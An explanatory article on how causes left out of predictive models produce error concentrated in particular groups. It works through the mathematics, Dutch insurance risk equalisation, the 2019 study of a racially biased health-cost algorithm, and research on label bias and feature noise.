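# Omitted causes and concentrated error in deployed AI systems

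## What happens when a model leaves out a cause

An omitted cause is a variable that helps produce an outcome but is missing from the system that predicts the outcome or acts on the prediction. Insurers, hospitals, courts and employers all use predictive systems, and their records never include everything that affects the outcome. Statisticians and economists have written extensively about how omitted causes affect regression models. Machine learning researchers have given the subject much less attention, as Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) observe in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*. The resulting errors often fall on particular groups of people, and within such a group they do not cancel out, even when they average zero over the whole population.

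### Basic terms

A predictive model takes recorded facts about a case (its inputs) and estimates some quantity (its target, or label). For example, an insurer's model might use a customer's age and last year's prescriptions to estimate next year's medical spending. Developers build the model from past cases in which they know both the inputs and the target, and they measure how far its estimates miss. The error is the actual value minus the estimate, so it is positive when the estimate is too low. The penalty for each case, called the loss, is usually the square of the error. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation, picks the model with the smallest average loss over all the cases.

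The estimate that minimizes expected squared error is the average outcome among everyone with the same inputs. Statisticians write it E[Y | X], the expected value of the outcome Y given the inputs X. Two people with identical records therefore get the same estimate, however much they differ in ways the records do not show.

A subgroup is any set of cases that share a property, whether or not anyone has recorded the property. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of African Americans aged 40 or over with a credit score above 700. A lender may know the score and age but have no data on race.

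A model is calibrated if its estimates match actual outcomes on average among cases with the same score. For example, about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk should fall ill. A model can be calibrated for the whole population but not for a subgroup, because estimates that are too low for some patients with the same score can offset estimates that are too high for others.

Some error is noise, meaning that no recorded variable predicts it and it averages to zero within every group one can name. Concentrated error has a nonzero average, or is much larger, in some identifiable group. Whether error counts as noise or as concentrated depends on what people have measured. Gruber and colleagues illustrate this with the roll of a die. The result is pure chance to an observer with no measurements, but an observer who had measured the starting position and every rotation could predict it.

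A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes an employer who finds that a prestigious education predicts good ratings at work. Earlier advantage may lead both to the education and to the assignments that earn good ratings. The employer can still use education to forecast ratings, but has no grounds for treating it as a measure of diligence.

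### Three places where a cause can be missing

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) draws a causal diagram of the decisions that predictive systems support. The diagram separates the model's inputs, the outcome the people in charge want to know, the proxy for that outcome in the data, and the actions of earlier decision-makers. An omission can occur at several of these points.

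A cause may be missing from the model's inputs. A physician can look at a new electrocardiogram while the model has only the patient's history, and a social worker hears things on the telephone that are never entered in a database. Poor measurement partly removes a cause in the same way, because the more error a variable contains, the less information the model can get from it. With enough error, the variable is about as useful as a missing one.

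A cause may be missing from the target a model is trained to predict, or from the objective if the system chooses actions by a score. Databases don't directly record medical need, recidivism or job performance, so developers train on a proxy such as cost of care, re-arrest or a manager's review. Label bias is the systematic gap between the proxy and the quantity that matters. The best-known case is an algorithm that predicted patients' medical costs instead of their needs.

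The third place is the record of earlier decisions that shaped the data. A court can observe whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge released that defendant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that detention therefore hides the outcomes that risk tools are meant to predict. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a closely related problem in medicine, long known as verification bias. Doctors order the definitive test only for some patients, and accuracy figures based on those patients can mislead. If the judge or doctor acted on something that nobody wrote down, that factor influenced which outcomes were observed but is missing from the data. Guerdan and colleagues point to re-arrest models that perform worse for groups that courts historically denied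 bail.

It can be hard to tell from a model's behaviour where the omission lies. An internal hiring algorithm at Amazon penalised résumés that contained terms like "women's". The usual explanation is that the target was biased, because past recruiters favoured men and the model reproduced their choices. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) shows that an omitted input could have produced the same penalty. If the data lack some job-relevant quality that differs on average between men and women, the model can use signs of gender as a stand-in for it.

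Researchers found an effect of this kind in 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They converted the application texts into numbers, trained a model to predict the admissions officers' scores (on a scale from 4 to 20), and then used language models to change names, pronouns and other signs of gender. The model scored the male version of an application 0.67 points lower on average than the female version. Models with a broader set of features, including information about past student performance that the text conversion captured poorly, showed almost no difference. The bias therefore probably came from an omitted input rather than from the officers' scores.

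### A worked example

In a simple example, an outcome depends on the recorded inputs and one unrecorded condition. The condition is independent of the inputs, so 10% of people with any given record have it, and it adds 10 units to their outcome. For now, the example ignores noise.

The inputs contain no information about who has the condition, so the best predictor adds the average contribution, 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit, to everyone's estimate. The estimate is then 9 units too low for the affected tenth and 1 unit too high for everyone else. The average error is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, and the model is calibrated across the population. The average squared error is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9, and the affected tenth accounts for 8.1 of that, or 90%.

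The 90% figure holds whatever the size of the effect. Let p be the share of people with the condition and b its effect. The model adds the average effect, pb, to everyone's prediction, which leaves an error of b(1 − p) for people with the condition and −pb for the rest. The affected group contributes p × b²(1 − p)² to the average squared error and the rest contribute (1 − p) × b²p², for a total of b²p(1 − p). The affected group's share of the squared error from the omission is therefore always 1 − p. If a condition affects 1% of people, 99% of that error falls on them.

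Noise makes this hard to notice in an overall score. Suppose noise adds 100 to the average squared error. A model that uses the condition as an input would score 100, and a model without it would score 109. A developer who compares the two may reasonably decide that a 9% difference does not justify collecting another variable, even though the second model's estimates for the affected tenth are still 9 units too low on average.

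The omission is even harder to see when the cause's effect is also missing from the training data. Suppose the affected people need 10 more units of care but never receive them, so the cost data don't reflect the extra need. A model trained on cost then fits its target perfectly but understates the need of the affected tenth by 10. Or suppose a judge recognises the condition and detains everyone who has it. The recorded outcomes then come only from people without the condition, so the model adds nothing for it, and its estimates are 10 too low if a court later applies them to people like those detained.

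| Where the condition is missing | Error for the affected tenth | Error for everyone else | Average squared error on the available data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 9 | −1 | 9 |
| Target | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Record of earlier decisions | 10 | 0 | 0 |

These cases are extreme because real judges sort imperfectly and real patients get some of the care they need. But they show how a model can pass every test on the available data and still fail completely for a tenth of the population.

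### The general formula

The example is one case of a general result for omitted inputs. Suppose that

Y = g(X) + bZ + noise,

where g is any function of the recorded inputs X, Z is the omitted cause, b is its effect, and the noise averages zero given X, Z and membership of a group G. The best prediction from X alone replaces Z with its average among people with the same inputs:

E[Y | X] = g(X) + b E[Z | X].

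Subtracting the prediction from the outcome removes g(X) and leaves b(Z − E[Z | X]) plus noise. Averaging over the members of G who have inputs X removes the noise as well:

**mean error in G at inputs X = b (E[Z | X, G] − E[Z | X]).**

The group's mean error is the effect of the omitted cause multiplied by the difference between the group's average level of that cause and the average among everyone with the same records, including the group. Gruber and colleagues derive a closely related expression for people with a given value of Z, and stress that the error arises even when Z is independent of the inputs.

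The formula gives 10 × (1 − 0.1) = 9 for the affected tenth in the example. It gives 10 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 2 for a neighbourhood where 30% of people have the condition, so the estimates there are 2 units too low on average. In a neighbourhood where 10% have it, the result is zero, and the leftover error looks like noise to anyone who studies only that neighbourhood.

The error also shrinks when the inputs closely predict the omitted cause. If prescriptions reveal almost perfectly who has a disease, leaving out the diagnosis adds little error, because E[Z | X] is already close to Z for each person. Under the best predictor, any group defined entirely by the inputs has a mean error of zero. If age is an input, for example, the best predictor already accounts for whether someone is over 60, so its errors average to zero in that group. An auditor who groups people only by the model's inputs will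 therefore miss the error caused by the omission.

Group membership can carry the missing information. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) reports experiments in which models that did not use group membership were miscalibrated for subgroups whenever the outcome still depended on membership after accounting for the inputs. Adding membership as an input restored calibration, but this is possible only if membership has been recorded. Bharti and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for developers who lack that record. If developers predict membership from the inputs and know the error rate of those predictions, they can calculate an upper bound on the model's bias and miscalibration in the true group.

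The formula describes averages, but an omitted variable can change the spread without changing the average. Gruber and colleagues mention annotators who differ in reliability. If the data do not identify the annotator, a model may be right on average for every annotator's cases, yet overstate its uncertainty for some and understate it for others.

More rows of the same data do not remove the error, because a larger sample only brings the fitted model closer to E[Y | X], and the error is in E[Y | X] itself. Mukundan and colleagues similarly note that when two accounts of a hidden variable fit all the observations equally well, more observations of the same kind cannot show which is correct. More data does not correct for faulty labels either. If 10% of people have a disease and a random 5% of all labels are wrong, the labels show a rate of 14% (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05), and a model trained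 on these labels will learn 14%, however many there are.

### Noise or concentrated error: a national payment formula

Dutch health insurers must accept every applicant and charge everyone on the same plan the same premium. To keep them from losing money on sick customers, they receive compensation based on a public formula that predicts each person's medical spending. This is called risk equalisation. The 2016 formula was fitted by ordinary least squares, which minimises average squared error, to data on about 17 million people. Its inputs included age, source of income, hospital diagnoses and prescriptions.

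*Incorporating self-reported health measures in risk equalization through constrained regression* (Withagen-Koster, van Kleef and Eijkenaar, 2020) examines a risk equalization formula's errors group by group. The mean error was zero for nearly all the groups defined by the formula's own health variables, as least squares guarantees. The paper then links the data to a health survey of some 380,000 adults, which exposed errors that an analyst with only the formula's variables would have taken for noise. For people who had reported fair or poor health, 27.6% of the total, the formula underpaid insurers by 494 euros per person per year. It overpaid by 156 euros for people who had reported good health and underpaid by 811 euros for those who had ever had a stroke.

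The formula's overall fit did little to reveal its errors for particular groups. The original formula explained 27.9% of the variation in individual spending. Withagen-Koster and colleagues refitted it so that the errors for both self-reported health groups were almost zero, and it still explained 27.6%, although the refit shifted errors onto other groups. American payment formulas use the same method. *Fair regression for health care spending* reports that developers typically judge these formulas by overall fit, while the formulas underpredict spending for some groups.

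*Risk Adjustment in Health Insurance Markets* (van Kleef, van Vliet and Oskam, 2023) found that the Dutch gap persisted under the 2021 formula. An insurer was still, on average, 556 euros a year better off with a customer in good self-reported health than with one in worse health. The conventional fix would be to add self-reported health as an input, but the regulator would need survey answers from the whole population. *High-risk pooling for mitigating risk selection incentives in health insurance markets* (Withagen-Koster, van Kleef and Eijkenaar, 2024) describes this as too costly and impractical. Insurers, however, can learn which customers lose them money by surveying only their own.

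### A misread coefficient is a different fault

Textbooks use the term "omitted-variable bias" for a problem with coefficients, the numbers by which a regression multiplies its inputs. Suppose that the outcome follows

Y = α + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + noise,

and an analyst fits a straight line to X₁ alone. The classical formula, which Mukundan and colleagues set out, is

**fitted slope − β₁ = β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁).**

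The covariance, Cov, measures how much X₁ and X₂ move together, and the variance, Var, measures how much X₁ varies. In the example, X₁ is a test score, X₂ is the quality of a student's schooling, and Y is performance at university. Better schooling goes with higher scores and also directly improves performance at university. A regression that omits schooling therefore gives the test score too large a coefficient, and an admissions office that reads the coefficient as a measure of ability attributes part of the effect of schooling to the student's ability.

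The slope formula concerns the interpretation of a coefficient and the group formula concerns wrong predictions. A model can have either fault without the other. In the worked example, the condition is independent of the inputs, so the covariance is zero and every coefficient is correct, but the predictions are 9 units too low for a tenth of people. For the reverse case, suppose β₁ is 2, β₂ is 10, and schooling quality rises by exactly half a unit with each point of the test score. The fitted slope is 2 + 10 × 0.5 = 7. The predictions have no group error, because schooling quality can be calculated exactly from the score. But coaching that raises a student's score by one point without improving the schooling will raise performance by 2, not by the 7 that someone would expect from the slope.

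*Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*, a simulation by the developers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, comes close to this second case. It generates hourly wages for 10,000 workers, and a college degree adds 2 units an hour. Ability raises both wages and the chance of having a degree. Leaving ability out inflates the coefficient on the degree, but the model still predicts wages about as well because ability varies little in this simulated population. A typical difference in ability changes wages by about 0.75 units an hour, compared with about 6 for a typical difference in parents' wages. An analyst who looked only at predictive accuracy would have no reason to doubt the coefficient.

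Researchers disagree about what to do when a model leaves out a cause. Some think the system usually predicts the wrong thing, so developers should change what it predicts. Others think the model lacks information and recommend measuring more. Others would find the groups in which the model fails and correct its predictions there, without first establishing the cause. Still others think prediction is a poor basis for decisions and that developers should reason about what causes what.

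## The view that the system predicts the wrong thing

Some researchers think that proxy targets cause the most serious errors. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue that algorithms trained on badly measured proxies can reproduce and scale up racial bias, and that this source of bias is harder to detect than others.

On this view, the developers need to set the model a different task. It already does well at the one they set, so adding inputs or improving the fitting method will not solve the problem.

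### How poor access becomes low predicted need

Sick people usually receive more care than healthy people, so medical cost is a fairly good guide to medical need. But cost also depends on whether patients can get to a doctor, take time off work and trust the advice they receive. Poor access lowers a patient's costs but not their need, which may grow if an illness goes untreated.

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for patients with good access, and patients with poor access receive only 80% as much. A patient with five conditions and poor access costs 5 × $2,000 × 0.8 = $8,000. A patient with four conditions and good access also costs $8,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives them the same score, although the first patient has 25% more conditions.

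The same gap appears when the predictions are imperfect. Let k be the yearly cost of each unit of need under good access, and let s be the share of that care that patients with poor access miss. Suppose the score R is calibrated for cost in both groups, so that patients with score R cost R on average whatever their access. Their average need is then R / k if they have good access and R / (k(1 − s)) if they have poor access. At any given score, therefore,

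**average need with poor access ÷ average need with good access = 1 / (1 − s).**

With s = 0.2 the ratio is 1.25, as in the example. A more precise cost model leaves it unchanged.

A score can be calibrated for cost in both groups only if the inputs contain some sign of who has poor access to care. Insurance claims do, because patients who received little care last year tend to receive little this year. A model can therefore predict low costs for these patients without any record of their race or income. The choice of inputs matters too, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines its effect in the same health problem.

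### The 2019 study of a deployed algorithm

The main evidence for this view comes from a commercial algorithm that health systems across the United States used to choose patients for extra care. Health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with patients' later costs and health. The researchers had its inputs, scores and target, along with the patients' medical records, which is more access than outsiders usually get to a commercial system.

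The algorithm selected candidates for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score were automatically considered. For patients above the 55th, the hospital sent information to their primary care doctors and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

The study covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All of them had insurance, so the results do not reflect a difference between insured and uninsured people. The algorithm did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict total medical spending in the following year.

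At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. Among patients with equal scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, so the larger count was not explained by milder cases of the same diseases. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier medical research, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that these gaps imply differences in mortality of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for blood sugar.

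Spending explains how patients with such different health could get the same score. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients. The difference was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. They were sicker, with 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients, yet they made fewer outpatient visits.

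The study does not establish why the spending differed. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest discrimination by doctors, distrust of the health system, and practical barriers such as transport and childcare. They cite a randomized trial in which Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when assigned a Black doctor rather than a White one. Any of these causes would make cost understate need, so a developer can see that the target is wrong without knowing how much each one contributes.

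### Why a check on cost misses the problem

A common test for bias compares average outcomes at the same score across races:

**E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],**

where R is the score and Y is the outcome. The result depends on which outcome the auditor chooses as Y.

Black and White patients given the same score by the algorithm went on to have similar costs. Costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5% of scores. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. These results are consistent because, if one group receives less care for the same illness, equal spending on the two groups implies unequal need.

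The purpose of the score is a reason to have it predict health rather than cost. In slides for a talk, Mullainathan (2021) argues that patients with the same score should have the same needs, because they receive the same treatment. An auditor with only the insurance claims and the vendor's accuracy figures would be comparing predicted cost with actual cost, and would find almost nothing wrong.

Writers on measurement disagree about whether a review of the target would have caught the error. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity evaluation would have approved cost as the target and cleared the model. Mukundan and colleagues, however, use the interpretation of spending as need to illustrate a problem with construct validity, the requirement that a measurement support the meaning people give it. The disagreement seems to depend on what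 the reviewer thinks cost is supposed to measure. Cost is a good measure of how much care people use, so a reviewer who asks only about use will approve it, even though it should be rejected as a measure of need.

### What happens when the target changes

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own, using the same method and again leaving out race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

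| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the top-risk group nearly doubled, from 14.1% to 26.7%, when the target changed from total cost to chronic conditions. This is strong evidence that the target mattered, because nothing else about the training changed. The three models differed much less in how well they found expensive or sick patients, so a developer who compared only those results could have defended any of the targets.

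The study's better-known figure comes from a simulated swap at the 97th percentile. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the next two candidates were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the group above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The swap measures how unequal the original selection was, but it is a poor forecast of what a new target would achieve. It uses patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to predict, which no real model predicts perfectly. It also brings in only Black patients, although some White patients below the cutoff must also have been sicker than some people above it. The retraining experiment is a better guide to what a developer could achieve with the available data. It starts from a lower figure (14.1% instead of 17.7%) because the researchers trained their cost model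 on this hospital's patients, while the manufacturer had used a national dataset.

### Doctors corrected little of the gap

The algorithm did not make the final decision. Doctors had information from the medical records and could have enrolled patients they recognised as sicker than their scores suggested. Among the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black.

To judge how much difference the doctors made, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated other ways of filling the same number of places. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made the group 18.3% Black. Selecting the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have made it 26.9% Black. The doctors raised the Black share by 0.9 percentage points over random selection, whereas the health-based choice would have raised it by 8.6. Even the 0.9 points may be chance, since the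 study found no significant difference between the actual enrolment and the random selection (P = 0.83).

Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the comparison does not isolate the doctors' judgement. Still, it gives little support to the idea that human review will make up for a bad target. Selecting everyone by predicted chronic conditions instead of the original scores would have raised the Black share to 29.2%.

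### Cost as a legitimate aim

The manufacturer had a reason to predict cost. Health systems run these programmes partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs may offer the largest savings. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, and it was standard in the industry. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost.

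The algorithm's stated purpose was to identify patients with complex health needs, so the difference in health is a prediction error. It would not be one if the hospital only wanted to find expensive patients, because a calibrated cost model would serve that purpose.

Even a hospital that cares mainly about savings should focus on avoidable costs rather than total cost. Care-management programmes increase some spending, such as on primary care and help at home, and work mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital. Predicting health would have captured almost as much of the avoidable costs as predicting total cost, since the patients selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 18.2% of them, compared with 18.7% for the total-cost model. The model trained on avoidable costs did better than both, at 21.5%, and its top-risk group was 21.0% Black.

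### Need has no single measure

Choosing a replacement for cost is harder. Health has many dimensions, and Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that no single measure captures it precisely. A count of chronic conditions, for example, gives heart failure the same weight as an underactive thyroid. Developers can combine several measures into an index, but then they must choose the weights. Mukundan and colleagues point out that these choices define what the index represents, so a good statistical fit cannot show that the weights are right.

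The count of conditions may also contain some of the bias it is meant to remove. People who rarely see a doctor can have few recorded diagnoses as well as low costs. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that limited resources and clinicians' judgement can affect the diagnoses in medical records. Agreement among several indicators doesn't rule out this bias, since they may all share it. Laboratory results help because they depend less on a doctor's opinion, but they exist only for patients whose tests were ordered. If Black patients' illnesses are more likely to go unrecorded, the real gap in health is larger than the study found, and a model trained on recorded conditions will still understate their need.

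Some targets are much easier to justify. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that ophthalmologists grade from photographs of the retina. Developers can check a model against those grades. General medical need has no comparable reference standard, so although predicting chronic conditions instead of cost is an improvement, the size of that improvement is uncertain. The remaining bias depends on how well the records capture illness in each group.

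Need is itself a stand-in for benefit. The hospital wants to enrol the patients who will benefit most from the programme, and it assumes that these are the patients with the greatest need. Obermeyer and colleagues note that identifying the patients who will benefit most means estimating the effect of treatment. A very sick patient whom the programme cannot help would still score highly on any measure of need.

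### Evidence beyond one hospital

The detailed results come from a single hospital, and patterns of access may differ elsewhere. The manufacturer partly addressed this by repeating the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance. By one measure of bias, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores.

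The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This makes it unlikely that the original finding was peculiar to one hospital, although the national data did not include people on public insurance. The 84% figure also measures success by chronic conditions alone, so it has the same weaknesses as that count.

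Evidence from other fields is less direct. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that recorded crime partly reflects how heavily the police watch a neighbourhood, and that supervisors' ratings of employees reflect racial and gender bias. Mukundan and colleagues mention labels for toxic language, which can depend on a writer's dialect. In each case a model could predict the label accurately and still misjudge people, much as a system that chooses actions can go wrong when its objective leaves out something important. These examples show only that the labels are unreliable, whereas the health study measures how much a deployed system would improve with a different target.

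### Choosing a target from a small sample

Comparing targets usually takes a lot of data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called AEquity that needs much less. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its inputs and then reconstructs them. The researchers train the network on samples of increasing size and track how the reconstruction error changes. They use the shape of the resulting curve to calculate a value for each group of patients. A higher value means the group's data are harder to learn from and a model would need more or better examples.

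To compare possible targets, the researchers use each one to sort patients into high-risk and low-risk categories, then calculate the values separately for the Black and White patients in each category. A large difference between the two groups suggests that the target has put different kinds of patients in the same category, as cost does when it groups Black patients with White patients who are less sick. AEquity recommends the target with the smallest difference.

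Gulamali and colleagues tested the method on the three targets from the 2019 study, using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data. When the target was total cost, the difference between Black and White patients in the high-risk category was 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). The scale is logarithmic (base 2), so one group would need about 1.4 times as many examples as the other. Avoidable cost also produced a significant gap, but for active chronic conditions the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.16, which is consistent with no difference. Models for all three targets had similar predictive power, so comparing their accuracy would not have singled out the two cost targets.

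The method therefore reached the same conclusion as the original experiment from a small fraction of the data. However, this was a weak independent test because the 1,024 patients were probably artificial. Gulamali and colleagues used publicly available data, and the 2019 study released only a synthetic version of its confidential records. The researchers also applied AEquity to samples of 400 people from a national health survey. It indicated that death within five years was a better target than death within one year, with differences of 0.60 and 1.00.

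A target such as hip replacement might select very similar Black and White patients and still be a poor guide to who needs a care manager. AEquity can therefore help developers choose among targets they already have reason to trust, but it cannot show that a target measures need well. If all the available targets are distorted, someone has to produce better labels, which Gulamali and colleagues say can be slow and expensive. They also acknowledge that the method cannot identify poor access as the cause of a difference unless the data contain information about access.

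### Practice since the study

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded in 2019 that label bias was fixable. They planned to work with the manufacturer on a better predictor of health and hoped other companies would make similar changes. Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress since then in *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a KFF podcast episode from June.

If one company changes its product, that does not ensure that hospitals will examine what the other systems they buy predict. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) writes that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance needed to detect inequity, while the federal government narrows its requirements. Runquist advises hospital leaders to audit tools for equity before buying them and to demand transparency from vendors. To check for label bias, a hospital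 needs to know what the model predicts and how that quantity relates to need in each group of patients. It can then compare the scores with its own medical records, as the 2019 study did.

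## The view that the system lacks information

A model with a well-chosen target can still fail some people because its inputs contain too little information about them. Some researchers therefore think developers should collect more information about each person. Their strongest argument concerns inputs that are more informative about one group than another. Suppose a hospital's records predict deaths accurately for one group of patients and poorly for a second. No training method can supply the missing facts about the second group, so a developer who wants equal errors from the existing records has to make predictions worse for some patients. If the hospital recorded those facts, predictions for the second group could improve without becoming worse for anyone else.

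Chen, Johansson and Sontag made this argument precise in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018). They set aside biased labels and assumed the target was the right one.

### Noise, bias and variance

Chen and colleagues split the average error in each group into three parts:

**group error = noise + bias + variance.**

The noise term is the error that the best possible predictor would still make with the same inputs, so only new variables can reduce it. The term is broader here than in the rest of this subject because it includes the effects of omitted causes as well as pure chance.

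The bias term measures how far the model's typical predictions are from the best possible ones. It is large for a group when the model is too simple to fit that group, as when a developer fits a straight line to a curved relationship. The remedy is to use a more flexible model.

The variance term measures how much the predictions would change if the developer trained the model on a different sample. It tends to be large for small groups, and more cases reduce it.

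The unrecorded condition that adds 10 units to an outcome illustrates the first two terms. Because 10% of the population has the condition, a model that ignores both the condition and where people live adds 1 unit to everyone's estimate. In a neighbourhood where 30% have it, the average squared error from the omission is 0.3 × 81 + 0.7 × 1 = 25. The model should add 3 units on average there, so (3 − 1)² = 4 of the error is bias, which a model that adjusted its estimates by neighbourhood could remove. The remaining 21 is noise. In a neighbourhood where 10% have the condition, the noise is 9 and the bias is zero.

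According to the paper's Proposition 1, no model can give groups with different amounts of noise equal expected errors unless it has new information, or more bias or variance than the best possible predictor. The best possible predictor has no bias or variance, so each group's error equals its noise. Without new information, a developer can equalise the errors only by adding bias or variance. In the two neighbourhoods, the lowest achievable errors without new information are 21 and 9, so equalising them requires adding at least 12 to the second.

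That conclusion is most straightforward for squared error. With yes-or-no predictions, a developer can lower one group's threshold for a positive prediction, and the model will then miss fewer true cases in that group but raise more false alarms. Chen and colleagues think it makes sense to sacrifice accuracy for equality only when the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure anything further.

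### Which gaps more cases narrowed

The noise term is hard to calculate directly when there are many inputs. Chen and colleagues instead trained models on samples of increasing size and fitted a curve to each group's error,

**error = αn^(−β) + δ,**

where n is the number of training cases. The first part shrinks as n grows. The second, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data, which consists of noise and any bias that the model cannot shed. If two groups' curves level off at different heights, more cases of the same kind will not close the gap.

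In one of their three experiments, the right remedy was clearly to add cases rather than features. The researchers predicted ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, of which only 18% were about books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men, but the estimated values of δ were almost identical. When the researchers held the number of reviews of men's books fixed and added reviews of women's books, the error for women's books fell below the error for men's. Adding features of the text lowered the overall error but did not narrow the gap.

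More training data only partly closed the gap in missed cases between women and men in the second experiment, which used 32,561 census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 44.8% of the women who earned that much and 38.8% of the men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap by 40%, but extrapolating the fitted curves gave a gap of about 4 percentage points even with unlimited data.

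The researchers then looked for where the gap was widest. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men, compared with 54.3% and 46.1% in all other occupations. Chen and colleagues suggest that the inputs explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories could help. Part of the difference may also arise because high earners were rarer among women, which lowers women's predicted chances and leaves more of the women who do earn a high income below the model's threshold.

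The third experiment used notes written during the first 48 hours of care for 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston to predict which of them would die in hospital. Some differences in error between ethnic groups narrowed as the training set grew. To find where the remaining differences were concentrated, the researchers sorted the notes into 50 topics by the words they contained. Error rates across ethnic groups ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 among cancer patients and from 0.05 to 0.20 among cardiac patients.

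For the cancer patients, Chen and colleagues estimated that more cases would not help, and they recommended adding laboratory results and more detailed histories. Error rates were about 12% for Hispanic patients with cancer and 25% for Black patients with cancer. Different death rates do not easily explain this gap, because the two groups died at similar rates in the hospital as a whole (10.3% and 10.9%). The experiment suggests that the system lacked information, but the researchers did not collect the extra variables, so it does not show that laboratory results would supply what was missing.

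### A badly measured cause is a partly omitted one

One group can also do worse even when everyone's records are equally good, as Khani and Liang proved in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2020). In their setup, an outcome depends on a true quantity z, such as a student's knowledge, but the model has only a noisy measurement of it, such as an exam score. The noise is random, equally large for everyone and unrelated to group membership, and the model has unlimited training data.

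Noise makes the score a less reliable guide to knowledge, so the best straight-line predictor partly discounts it and pulls each estimate towards the population average. The fraction by which it does so is

**λ = Var(noise) / (Var(z) + Var(noise)).**

The system therefore gives estimates that are too low for people in groups with high average knowledge and too high for people in groups with low average knowledge. If each unit of z adds β to the outcome, the groups' mean errors differ by λβ times the difference between their average values of z.

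In Khani and Liang's example, β is 1, one group averages 1, and a second group, half as large, averages 4. The population average is 2. The variance of z is 8/3 and that of the noise is 1, so λ is 3/11. On average, the estimates are 0.55 too low for the second group and 0.27 too high for the first. Without a measurement of z, the model would estimate 2 for everyone, and the errors would be 2 and 1. The errors with the noisy score are 3/11 as large. Omitting a variable is the limiting case in which the noise is infinite and λ is 1.

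Adding group membership to the inputs brings each group's average error to zero, but the model then gives different estimates to people with the same knowledge, because it uses membership to fill in what the score leaves uncertain. In the example, two students who know the same amount but belong to different groups would receive estimates 1.8 units apart on average.

Khani and Liang tested their results by adding noise to three real datasets and by removing inputs one after another. The gaps grew where the groups differed, as with race in data on crime in American communities. They barely changed between male and female law students, whose records were similar on average. These datasets do not strictly follow the linear relationship that the theory assumes, so the theory seems to hold at least roughly outside its assumptions.

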